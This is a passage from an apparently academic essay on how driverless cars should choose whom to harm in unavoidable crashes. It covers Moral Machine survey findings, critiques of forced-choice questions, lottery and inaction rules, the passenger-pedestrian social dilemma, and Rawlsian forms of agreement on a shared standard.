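Most of these correlations make intuitive sense. Collectivistic cultures often emphasise respect for older people, and where few people obey traffic signals, it seems harsh to let someone die for ignoring one. But Awad and colleagues don't claim to have found the causes, and the correlations are moderate. Even a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings.

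The correlation with inequality is a reason for caution about turning these preferences directly into software. If people in unequal countries favour the rich because they are used to seeing the rich do better, a car that followed local opinion would reproduce that inequality when choosing whom to save.

### Why strength still matters

Countries that share the same preferences can still want different decision rules if the strength of those preferences differs. Suppose people in one country care twice as much about saving an extra life as about saving a younger one, and people in another have the opposite priorities. Both would have a car spare two children rather than one pensioner. But if the car must hit either one child or two pensioners, the first country would spare the pensioners and the second would spare the child.

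Premise 2 of the argument, that people disagree deeply about what the rule should be, is therefore only partly right. The Moral Machine data show broad agreement that the number and age of the people at risk matter, different views about how much they matter, and a near-even split within most countries over whether to spare passengers or pedestrians. They don't show whole societies with opposite values. Disagreement about weights leaves room for compromise that opposite values would not, since a weight can be set somewhere in the middle.

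### Who answered

The Moral Machine's 2.3 million visitors came because the site had gone viral, and were not selected to represent their countries. Among those who gave their details, only 27% were women, and most had been to college. The site was available in ten languages, not including Hindi, Bengali or Indonesian, though its scenarios were mainly pictures. One country supplied 448,125 respondents, about a fifth of the total, so the global averages lean towards the places where the site was popular.

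At the other extreme, one country qualified for the analysis with 101 respondents. If each of them completed one session, they gave about 200 answers in the age scenarios, and the margin of error on the effect of age would be roughly ±0.12. The gap between the countries with the smallest and largest effects is only about 0.2, so some of the apparent variation between countries must be chance, especially among those with small samples.

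Awad and colleagues tried to correct the American results by reweighting respondents to match census data on age, sex, income and education. All the effects kept their direction and order except the preference for pedestrians over passengers. That preference matters most for choosing between a casualty-minimising and a passenger-protecting rule, and it is also the most sensitive to who happened to visit the site. Reweighting also assumes that, for example, the older women who played the game think like the older women who didn't. The researchers did not reweight the results for the other 129 countries.

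The researchers point out that entirely unreliable data would not line up with established cultural and economic differences. They also argue that their visitors resemble the tech-savvy people who are likely to use driverless cars first. That resemblance helps in studying likely buyers, but the pedestrians who have to share the road with the cars are a much broader group.

### Trolley cases in 42 countries

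The same website also had a "Classic" mode with three trolley cases. The first two are Thomson's story of the passer-by, called Switch, and her version in which the side track leads back to the five, called Loop. In the third, Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country.

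On average across the 42 countries, 81% of participants would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. People everywhere seem to give some weight to the extra track in Loop, though Thomson doubted that it could matter so much. Awad and colleagues think basic features of human thinking explain such a uniform pattern more easily than cultural norms do.

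The level of support varied much more. Americans were far more willing to sacrifice the one person than people in China or Japan were. But the United States is among the most willing of the Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least willing of the Eastern ones, so studies that compare only these countries probably exaggerate the gap between East and West.

The researchers found a closer link with relational mobility, how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Its correlation with support for the sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. Earlier experiments found that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, and the researchers suggest that the link arises because looking untrustworthy does more harm where lost friends are hard to replace. If so, some of the variation between countries may reflect what people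 are willing to say rather than what they believe.

This study isn't an independent check on the Moral Machine, because it drew on visitors to the same site. Three quarters of those who described themselves were men, and three quarters were under 32. Other evidence points the same way, however. Awad and colleagues cite Many Labs 2, a large replication project that tested the same three cases in 19 countries. Participants were more willing to act in Switch than in Loop in 17 of them, although the difference was statistically significant in only 11. The other two countries had very small samples. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a farming population in Nicaragua, found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several, so that view isn't limited to young male internet users. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* covers Eastern, Southern and Western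 countries and also finds that judgements depend on the details of the case.

Footbridge is the dilemma on which countries are most likely to have taken opposite sides. Support averaged 51% and varied widely between countries, so most participants in some countries almost certainly approved of pushing the person, while most in others did not. They disagreed about whether one may use somebody's body to save other people. A driverless car would seldom face that question, since it would rarely need to hit one person to stop something from hitting others. Steering away from a larger group and towards a smaller one is much closer to Switch, where support averaged 81%.

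## Whether the way of asking creates the disagreement

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to send the car into one group or the other. Someone who thought a victim's sex should make no difference had no way to say so, and their click still counted towards the average for men or for women. The format of the question, more than people's views, might therefore explain some of the preferences the site measured and some of the differences between countries.

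### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. Participants answered one general question at a time, such as whether driverless cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. About half, selected at random, had to pick one of the two answers. The rest could also say the cars should treat the lives of men and women equally.

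Of the people who had to choose, 87.7% saved the women, but of those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the eight questions, all except the one about saving more people or fewer. On the question about age, about 80% chose it.

The two figures for sex are compatible. A person who wants cars to ignore sex may still lean slightly towards saving women if she has to answer and has no other basis for choosing. Her answer to a forced choice could reflect either that slight preference or a conviction that cars should look for women and spare them.

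Bigman and Gray describe their forced-choice results as a close match to the Moral Machine's. Both sets of results favoured sparing women, but the share was 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's study, far above the 50% to 65% in the Moral Machine's various countries. The gap is probably because Moral Machine scenarios also showed who was crossing legally and which way the car was heading, so visitors with no preference between men and women could decide on those grounds.

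Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The answers might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race.

The phrase "treat equally" makes an answer sound appealing and leaves out the fact that someone dies. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer was therefore reworded to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% now wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

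A third study asked 993 Americans which of two driverless cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. This is weak evidence about age, because respondents had to judge all the personal features together. Someone who approved of sparing children but objected to sparing executives could not accept one without the other.

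### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues (2020) published a reply alongside the criticism. They conceded that visitors to their site couldn't state a preference for equality, but argued that visitors could still act on one. The two outcomes in every scenario differed in at least two respects, so anyone who wanted to ignore age could choose based on another difference. If millions of people had done this, age would have had almost no effect.

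This argument works better for age than for sex. The effect of age was 0.49, so at most 51% of visitors can have been ignoring it, even if everyone else always spared the younger group. That is well short of Bigman and Gray's 80%. For sex, no country's effect was much above 0.3, so in every country about 70% of visitors or more could have been ignoring it. The Moral Machine data are therefore compatible with a large majority who don't want cars to consider sex.

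Awad and colleagues also objected to the wording. The first two answers in Bigman and Gray's first study contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They suggested that an equally accurate third answer would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that the plainer wording of the second study reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On sex, however, support fell by only about five points.

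The reply also contained new data. After their 13 decisions, Moral Machine visitors could open a page with nine sliders. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and users could choose the middle to treat the two equally. Among the 585,531 users analysed, the settings leaned clearly towards saving humans, larger numbers, the young, and pedestrians who were crossing legally. For sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course versus swerving, the most common setting was the middle.

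Social status was the one clear mismatch. Users tended to save higher-status characters in the scenarios, but the same users mostly set the status slider to the middle. Awad and colleagues suggest that the scenarios exposed an implicit bias, and that these users would probably be unhappy to see a car act on it.

The sliders are arguably better evidence than either side's original questions, since they let users give a neutral answer without describing it in loaded words. But each slider started at a position that the website had estimated from the user's own forced choices. Over 99% of users moved at least one slider, and the pattern was similar among those who had moved the slider in question, but a user who only nudged it would have stayed close to that estimate. The users were also self-selected at two stages, first by finding the site and then by agreeing to explain their decisions.

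### Impartiality still needs a rule

Bigman later helped revise his own criticism. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that "equality" is the wrong name for what people were choosing. They prefer "impartiality", which they use, following the philosopher Bernard Gert, to mean only that the victims' personal characteristics have no influence on the decision.

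A programmer can be impartial in this sense and still not know what a car should do. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Even if it ignores their sex, it could stay on course, draw lots, or alternate between staying and swerving from one such crash to the next. If it stays on course, the woman dies because she happened to be in the way. That is impartial, but it arguably isn't equal treatment, since she had no chance of surviving.

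Researchers still conflate equal treatment with randomisation. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of how groups discuss such dilemmas, participants could choose a "treat equally" rule, which the researchers added in response to criticism of forced choices. The researchers equate this rule with randomisation, although a person might want equal treatment but dislike lotteries.

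Paulo and colleagues give an example in which impartial rules lead to very different results. A car is about to hit a mother and her child. If it stays on course, it will kill both. If it swerves left, it will kill only the child, and if it swerves right, it will kill only the mother.

| Rule | What the car does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Stays on course | 2 |
| Lottery among all three paths | Takes each path one time in three | 1.33 |
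| Save the most lives | Swerves, but the rule doesn't say which way | 1 |
| Save the most lives, then draw lots | Swerves left or right with equal probability | 1 |

None of these rules depends on age. Someone dies unnecessarily under the inaction rule, and a third of the time under the three-way lottery. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a combination like the last one may be justified in such cases.

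The philosophical argument for lotteries goes back at least to 1977, when John Taurek imagined someone who can save either two strangers or one other stranger. As Bradley explains in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Taurek thought the rescuer should toss a coin, because only that treats each person with the appropriate respect. The principle seems to be that everyone should have an equal chance of survival, and that this chance should be as high as possible. For the mother and child, this supports the combined rule, which gives each a one-in-two chance, over the three-way lottery, which gives each only one in three. But when the choice is between one stranger and two, the same principle rules out simply saving the larger group.

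### Staying on course or drawing lots

Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants nine questions each to find out which impartial rule people prefer. In every question, a driverless car's brakes had failed and it could hit one of two people: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, a man or a woman. Participants could name the victim or choose an impartial rule. Each pair came up three times, once each with inaction, a lottery and alternation as the impartial rule.

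Participants chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. They chose it in 90% of questions about sex and 74% of those about status, but only 41% of those about age. Inaction was the most popular rule, at 76%, followed by the lottery at 67% and alternation at 61%. The researchers find the appeal of inaction understandable because it involves no deliberate decision to kill someone.

According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, participants in earlier experiments by Meder and colleagues also generally preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, even when that didn't minimise the expected loss. They stood by this judgement if they learned that someone had been hit, but judged a swerve much more harshly after a bad outcome. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which summarises the same work, adds that participants mostly rated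 staying in lane as more moral for a computer-driven car than for a human driver.

Other researchers have found considerable support for lotteries. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, point out that a machine can draw lots instantly and that outsiders can check its code, whereas a person who claims to have tossed a coin may have cheated. They asked 389 Americans about an empty driverless car that had to kill either one pedestrian on one pavement or two on the other. Most (67.6%) wanted the car to kill the one, but 30.6% wanted it to draw lots. A lottery would kill 1.5 people on average, so nearly a third of participants accepted an average of half a death more per crash than if the car always killed the one.

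The same researchers ran a version with real losses. German students earned an average of €8.70 from a tedious task. Some of them then had to decide whether one fellow student or two would lose their earnings, or let the computer draw lots. Of the 52 deciders facing imaginary losses, 34.6% chose the lottery, compared with 46% of the 50 facing real ones. Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that lotteries are more appealing when the harm is real, but with so few people, the 11-point gap could easily be due to chance.

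At least some people seem to regard a lottery as the right thing to do, rather than just a way to avoid deciding. When 72 other students rated the morality of the options, half gave the most points to the person who drew lots, and 45.8% to the person who took the money from one student.

Support was higher still, at 51.1%, when Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 372 Americans about a hospital algorithm that could send a specialist to only one of two patients. One patient was 50 and had a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 and had an 85% chance. The older patient was chosen by 32% of respondents and the younger by 16.9%. Even people who want to do the most good can disagree here, because the older patient is more likely to survive but the younger one probably has more years to gain.

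De Freitas and Cikara studied people's anger in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021). Their main finding, as Paulo and colleagues report it, was that cars that deliberately kill members of a particular group, such as the old or the young, outrage people more than cars that pick victims at random, even when the person doesn't favour the victims' group. De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer randomness. Paulo and colleagues think that people may just dislike discrimination, and that random selection was the only way to avoid it in that study.

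The most recent evidence for lotteries is *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026). In three experiments on crashes that forced a choice between one life and many, they found robust support for a 50:50 rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival. The preference persisted when they changed the framing and when they added other probability-based rules.

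### How the studies could all be right

Participants in these studies chose from different options. Paulo and colleagues never offered inaction and a lottery in the same question. In each question, participants chose between one of these rules and killing a particular kind of person, so the result shows that more people accept inaction than accept a lottery, but not which they would choose if offered both. In Bodenschatz and colleagues' car case, the pedestrians stood on the pavements on either side, and participants could not choose to keep the car on course.

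Who is at risk probably matters as well. If both possible victims are pedestrians, staying on course kills whoever happens to be in front of the car, which is a kind of lottery. But in a standard brake-failure case, where the choice is between passengers and pedestrians, staying on course always kills the pedestrians, so the inaction rule protects passengers. Someone who wants to be neutral between the two groups needs a different rule, and a 50:50 lottery is the obvious one. This could explain why inaction did well in Paulo and colleagues' study and equal chances did well in Matros and colleagues'. To check, researchers would have to offer the same people both rules in both kinds of crash.

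"Staying on course" also meant different things in the two studies. Meder and colleagues' car stayed in its lane and braked hard, as driving instructors recommend, whereas the Moral Machine's car had no brakes and continued without slowing. That may be why the Moral Machine's visitors preferred staying to swerving by only 53% to 47%.

The way researchers present a crash seems to matter less than the answers they offer. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written surveys and found the results broadly comparable. But Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, found that people who watched 3D animations gave more weight to physical harm and to the vulnerability of the people involved, and less to damage to the car, than people who saw simple 2D drawings. The animations had colour, depth and movement, so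 it's hard to tell what caused the difference.

### Where agreement holds up, and where it doesn't

Most people want a driverless car to ignore sex, fitness and status, and they say so when surveys offer that option. This holds whether the neutral answer is worded pleasantly or bluntly, offered on a slider, or (for sex and status) stated as a specific decision rule. Countries in the Moral Machine study differed in how strongly they favoured women and high-status people, but these differences matter little for choosing a rule if most people would rather leave both features out. However, Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, and Awad and colleagues' slider results combine all countries.

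Saving more people is also popular under nearly every method. It was the only preference that held up in Bigman and Gray's first study, and people also favor it when they distribute risk instead of choosing victims. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes an experiment in which participants set a driverless car's position between two other vehicles. They kept it in the middle when both vehicles carried the same number of people, and otherwise moved it closer to the one with fewer. But a substantial minority would draw lots rather than choose to save two people over one, and Matros and colleagues' results suggest that support for saving the greater number is less firm when passengers are at risk. Opinion on pedestrians who break the law depends heavily on the wording.

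Age is the hardest case. The share of people who want the car to ignore age falls as the neutral answer becomes more explicit about what will happen.

| Study | Neutral answer | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, study 1 | Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally | 77% |
| Bigman and Gray, study 2 | Decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering age | 61% |
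| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, draw lots or alternate | 41% |

The last figure comes from only 102 people and could be off by nearly ten points, but an error that large wouldn't eliminate the gap. Forcing people to choose had hidden this split by making them appear to agree on saving the young.

Hardly anyone wants to save the old at the expense of the young. In Paulo and colleagues' study, the 59% who rejected the impartial rules for age all wanted to save the child. People disagree about whether the car may favour the young at all, and those who believe in equality can take either side. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* distinguishes egalitarian treatment, which forbids any use of age, from egalitarian consideration, which gives everyone's wellbeing the same weight and can therefore favour a child who has more years left to enjoy.

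The same paper reports a virtual-reality experiment in which participants had to drive into one of two people. About 90% saved a child over an adult, and about as many saved a child over an elderly person, but only 72% saved an adult over an elderly person. A rule that protects children would therefore probably attract more support than one that ranks adults by age, although these participants, like the Moral Machine's visitors, couldn't refuse to choose.

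## Why people approve of a rule they would not ride under

Saving the greater number stays popular however researchers ask about it, but few surveys also ask whether people would ride in a car that might kill them to save more people. In 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues asked both questions in six online surveys of Americans, who received 25 cents each. Many of the people who approved of the rule didn't want it in their own car.

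### Six surveys

In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how the cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median rating was 85. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. In that survey, 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

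In the third survey, respondents imagined themselves in the car. Even those who imagined a family member beside them rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. Bonnefon and colleagues then asked respondents how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 19 out of 100 for a casualty-minimising car and 50 for a passenger-protecting one, although the second would kill 10 or 20 pedestrians. Respondents were not eager to buy either car.

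The fourth survey helps rule out the possibility that people simply dislike cars that swerve into someone. Its 267 respondents divided 100 points among several algorithms, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and then by how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that killed one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three. One that killed its own passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for buying such a car.

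The last two surveys were about the law. Respondents to the fifth again rated the sacrifice as moral (median 70), but their average support for legally enforcing it was below the midpoint in every version. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required the car to minimise casualties.

These ratings don't predict sales. A fall from 59 to 21 on a scale of likelihood doesn't mean that 38% of buyers would decide against buying, and respondents gave their ratings just after imagining their own deaths, in some versions with their child in the car. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and might not last.

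### The social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues call this pattern a social dilemma. Everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each person does better still by leaving it to others.

In a hypothetical city of ten million people, everyone both rides in driverless cars and walks. Ten times a year, a car has to kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians. The table gives one resident's yearly risk of dying in such a case.

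| | Other cars minimise casualties | Other cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises casualties | 1 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Her car protects its passenger | Almost 0 | 3 in a million |

She lowers her own risk by one in a million if she picks the protective car, whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons this way, they all face a risk of three in a million instead of one in a million. She can sincerely want casualty-minimising cars on the road and still not want to own one.

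The example depends on people walking as much as they ride. A resident who drives everywhere faces a risk of one in a million if all cars minimise casualties and none if all cars protect their passengers, so the casualty-minimising rule only increases her risk. Someone who can't afford a driverless car gets the rule's protection as a pedestrian without ever taking on the passenger's risk. Their interests conflict, and appealing to a shared advantage won't settle it.

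### How a life-saving rule could cost lives

Governments often deal with social dilemmas by making everyone cooperate. Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of compulsory vaccination before children start school, which some parents resist for similar reasons. They argue that a law requiring driverless cars to minimise casualties could put off so many buyers that more people would die overall.

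Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and that driverless cars prevent 80% of them among their users. If everyone used the cars, they would save 32,000 lives a year, so each percentage point of adoption saves 320. Suppose also that a compulsory casualty-minimising rule would save another 100 lives a year at full adoption. If the rule deters one person in a hundred from using the cars, it saves 99 lives a year but leads to 320 more deaths. It does more harm than good if it deters more than about one user in 320.

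If dilemma cases are as rare as many engineers think, the rule saves even fewer lives, and even less reluctance to buy the cars would cancel the benefit. But rarity also makes the reluctance hard to justify. Suppose the rule saves its 100 lives by sacrificing 50 passengers to spare 150 pedestrians. Someone who refuses the car to avoid a share in those 50 deaths gives up a share in 32,000 prevented ones, 640 times as many. The paradox holds only while buyers pay more attention to the imagined crash than to the accident figures. Bonnefon and colleagues were worried that people would delay adopting the cars, not that they would refuse them permanently.

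### Passengers, pedestrians and onlookers

Pedestrians can't reject a rule by refusing to buy the car, and the early surveys rarely asked people to imagine being a pedestrian. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) describes four experiments that randomly assigned 1,390 people in Germany to the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer. Participants had 15 seconds to choose whether a car that couldn't stop should hit an obstacle, killing everyone in the car, or hit the people on the road.

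In all four experiments, participants playing pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passengers, and those playing passengers were the least willing. When one passenger faced two or more pedestrians, most participants wanted to sacrifice the passenger. In the experiment with an older and more varied sample, this was true even of those playing the passenger. When several passengers faced one pedestrian, participants were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian. Observers tended to side with the larger group.

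Perhaps the self-sacrificing passengers only wanted to look good. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment with a technique called the Crosswise Model, which hides each person's answer from the researchers. A participant reads two statements, one sensitive and one harmless, such as "I was born in November or December". She reports only whether she agrees with exactly one of them, or with both or neither. If about a sixth of people have birthdays in those months and a share $\pi$ agrees with the sensitive statement, the share answering "both or neither" is

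$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{6}\pi + \tfrac{5}{6}(1-\pi), \quad\text{so}\quad \pi = \frac{5 - 6\lambda}{4}$$

If 40% answer "both or neither", for example, 65% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell which participants they are. Mayer and colleagues found no sign that embarrassment had inflated support for self-sacrifice. However, the technique can't detect people who honestly misjudge what they would accept, and the researchers asked how the car should act, not whether participants would buy it.

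Other experiments also find that people favour their own side. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) put participants in virtual reality, where "pedestrians" saw the car coming at them. According to Mayer and colleagues, the pedestrians leaned towards sacrificing the passenger, but both sides agreed on saving the larger number. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* pools more than ten thousand decisions from seven studies and also finds that choices shift with perspective. It reports that telling people to think as observers doesn't necessarily remove the bias, so surveying bystanders may not produce a neutral verdict.

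People may also be less reluctant to ride under such a rule than the first surveys suggested. In *Understanding Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), participants imagining themselves as passengers were more inclined to use a car that protected them when one pedestrian was at risk. When several pedestrians were at risk, participants mostly showed no preference among a car that protected them, one that sacrificed them and one that chose at random.

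It may weaken further when people choose between risks rather than certain deaths. People who set a driverless car's position between two other vehicles tend to give more room to the one carrying more people, and Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, found that they do so about as much when they imagine sitting in the driverless car themselves. The 1,807 German participants could move the car sideways in 99 small steps. A collision would kill everyone involved, and driving exactly in the middle made a collision least likely. Participants who imagined themselves in the car and moved it away from the fuller vehicle were therefore accepting a higher chance of their own death to make a worse crash less likely.

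They didn't accept much more of it. According to the regression results, a vehicle with five people instead of one got about eight extra steps of room. Krügel and Uhl also excluded more than half of the 4,104 people they recruited for failing at least one of two comprehension questions. Even so, the study suggests that people who refuse to ride in a car that would kill them to save others might tolerate one that shifts a little risk onto them.

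### Who chooses the setting

A carmaker could try to avoid the problem by letting each owner choose how their car makes these decisions. Philosophers call this a personal ethics setting, and a single rule for every car a mandatory ethics setting. Gogoll and Müller argued for the mandatory kind in 2017 because, as *Will Customers’ Understanding of the Trolley Dilemma Hinder Their Adoption of Robotaxi?* (2024) summarises their argument, personal settings would most likely lead to a prisoner's dilemma, the trap shown in the table above. In the invented city, 30 people a year die under free choice and ten under a mandate. Residents who walk as much as they ride should therefore welcome the mandate even if they care only about themselves.

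The main advantage of a personal setting is that the passenger consents to it. Lin's objection to a car that sacrifices an unwitting passenger disappears if the passenger chose the setting herself. But the pedestrians never agreed to her choice, and if she chooses to protect herself, they die in her place. Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether a buyer who knowingly picks such a setting is to blame for the consequences. She would seem to bear at least some blame, since she decided calmly and well in advance, just as the programmers would have.

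*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* proposes a hybrid in which the default settings are mandatory. Many people never change defaults, so this might get most of the benefit of a mandate with less resentment. But the people who most want to protect themselves could still do so if the settings allowed it.

*No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both kinds of setting, arguing that programming a car to choose one human life over another is bound to cause serious moral damage. A car without a setting still needs a default, and in December 2025 Hölzer argued that it should brake and not swerve. Part of his case is that philosophers have never solved the trolley problem, so they have no convincing justification for redirecting a vehicle towards one person.

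People would readily accept a braking rule, because it never steers a passenger into a wall. But if braking isn't enough, the pedestrians die, however many there are. The rule avoids the social dilemma by giving up the lives that a casualty-minimising rule would have saved. It could still save more lives overall if it led more people to use self-driving cars.

One compromise is to let chance decide whether a car sacrifices or saves its passenger. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, suggests that this might be acceptable to society and still leave users some sense of protection. If every car in the invented city used a 50:50 lottery, 20 people a year would die on average, halfway between the figures for the two fixed rules. An owner who secretly switched her car to full protection would gain only half as much as before, but she would still be tempted,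 so somebody would have to make the lottery compulsory.

In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, another 2025 paper, Rafiee supports random choice among legally and morally justifiable outcomes for a more practical reason. If pedestrians knew that cars would always spare them, some might grow careless, and criminals could stop a car by stepping into the road. But even if cars chose at random, a criminal could still stop most of them this way, because they would brake for him if they had room.

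### Hiring a ride instead of buying a car

Much of this debate is about customers choosing a driverless car to buy. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, asks whether hired driverless cars will replace private ones as the main way of getting around, and answers "Maybe". They are already common in parts of some American cities. The article describes one author's ride in a Waymo that couldn't change lanes because another Waymo was next to it.

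*Will Customers' Understanding of the Trolley Dilemma Hinder Their Adoption of Robotaxi?* expects operators to set one rule for all passengers, because the cars are shared. Individual owners and passengers would then not choose the rule, but a company could still try to win customers by promising to protect them first. In the paper's experiment, 299 people in China learned either that all robotaxis would sacrifice their passengers to save a much larger group of pedestrians or that all robotaxis would put passengers first. The second group was significantly more willing to use the service.

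So people still have this preference when they hire a car instead of buying one. But the questionnaire stated the rule, which taxi companies don't normally do. The paper notes that people rarely refuse an ordinary taxi because of what the driver might do in a dilemma.

An operator's incentives also differ from a private owner's. If an operator has to pay similar compensation for a dead pedestrian and a dead passenger, its cheapest outcome is usually the one with the fewest deaths. Liability would then encourage it to adopt the casualty-minimising rule, while competition for passengers would encourage it to protect them first, at least if they knew and cared about the rule. A robotaxi that is empty between fares can also swerve into a wall with no passenger at risk, so the operator loses only the car.

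However, people may still blame a passenger who hires the car. In the seven experiments of *Not in Control, but Liable?*, 2,668 people judged crashes in which a vehicle injured a pedestrian. They held robotaxi passengers and owners of private driverless cars more responsible than passengers in a conventional taxi, though none of the passengers or owners had been driving. A robotaxi passenger could therefore get some of the blame for a decision rule she neither chose nor knew about.

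## What would count as agreement, and whether it is needed

According to Premise 3 of the argument, a shared standard needs agreement, and people disagree too deeply to reach it. Whether that is true depends on what they would have to agree about. Two people can support the same rule for different reasons, and someone who dislikes a rule can still accept that parliament had the right to make it.

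### Five kinds of agreement

In the brake-failure case, a driverless car will kill three pedestrians on a crossing unless it swerves into a wall and kills its one passenger. Unanimity, the most demanding kind of agreement, means that every member of society endorses the same rule for this case. Everyone, including the people who plan to ride in the car, would have to say that it should hit the wall. If a shared standard requires unanimity, premise 3 is clearly true, since about a quarter of respondents in Bonnefon and colleagues' first survey didn't think it more moral to sacrifice the passenger, even to save ten pedestrians. But by that measure, no society has a shared standard on speed limits or taxes either.

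Convergence after reflection is the agreement people would reach if they knew the relevant facts, set their biases aside and thought for long enough. Someone may want the car to stay on course because she expects a rule that makes it swerve to scare buyers away from a safer technology. If sales figures proved her wrong, she might join those who would send the car into the wall. Philosophers often call this kind of reflection a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgments about cases and her general principles until they fit together. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, think the search is unlikely to produce a consensus among people who start from different convictions. It is also hard to know what a whole population would think under conditions it has never been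 in.

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, didn't expect a free society to agree on one religion or one complete moral theory. He thought that only the oppressive use of state power could keep such an agreement going. In an overlapping consensus, people with conflicting outlooks all support one standard, each for moral reasons of their own. Three people might agree in this way that the car should hit the wall:

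- A utilitarian prefers one death to three.
- A contractualist asks which rule she would choose if she didn't know which of the four people she was. Swerving gives her a 3/4 chance of survival, and staying on course gives her 1/4.
- A follower of Foot reasons that the car will injure somebody whatever it does, so it should do the least injury it can.

Their consensus has gaps. If there is only one pedestrian, the death tolls are equal, the contractualist's chances are even, and neither injury is the lesser one, so the three have no common rule to offer. Moral Machine visitors were almost evenly split between sparing passengers and sparing pedestrians.

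Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, or modus vivendi. If car owners accept the swerving rule only because pedestrians outnumber them at elections, they will drop it as soon as they have the votes, whereas parties to an overlapping consensus would keep the rule even if their own side became dominant. Rawls's example of a modus vivendi is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers had a duty to repress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration if it became dominant. A pedestrian who supports the casualty-minimising rule only until she buys a car is in a similar position.

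Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus for a society's main political and economic institutions, and he didn't assume that one is always possible. He doubted that utilitarians could join his, because restricting some people's liberties might maximise welfare. In the brake-failure case, however, utilitarians are the easiest people to include.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described a more modest kind of agreement, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a particular point without agreeing on the theory behind it. Utilitarians and Kantians can both support a speed limit without settling whose moral theory is right. A safety committee might likewise decide that a car should hit the wall in one particular case, without giving a general principle. That decision would not cover a car with two passengers, or a case with a single pedestrian. Courts can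 leave such gaps because a new case gets a new hearing. A car's software has to do something in every situation it meets, so programmers would have to extend the committee's decisions to cases it never discussed. The theories suggest different ways of extending them, so some of the disagreement would return.

Finally, people may agree only on a fair procedure. A man who thinks the car should protect its passenger can lose the argument in parliament and still accept that he is bound by a law that sends the car into the wall. Savulescu and colleagues note that in a democracy even a law without public support can be legitimate if the public took part in making it, for example by electing the legislators. People accept most of the laws they dislike on this basis. But few would accept every result of such a procedure. If parliament told cars to aim for members of a religious minority, nobody in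 that minority would have a duty to respect the law. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) argue in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* that a majority's preference can become law in a constitutional democracy only if it doesn't violate fundamental rights.

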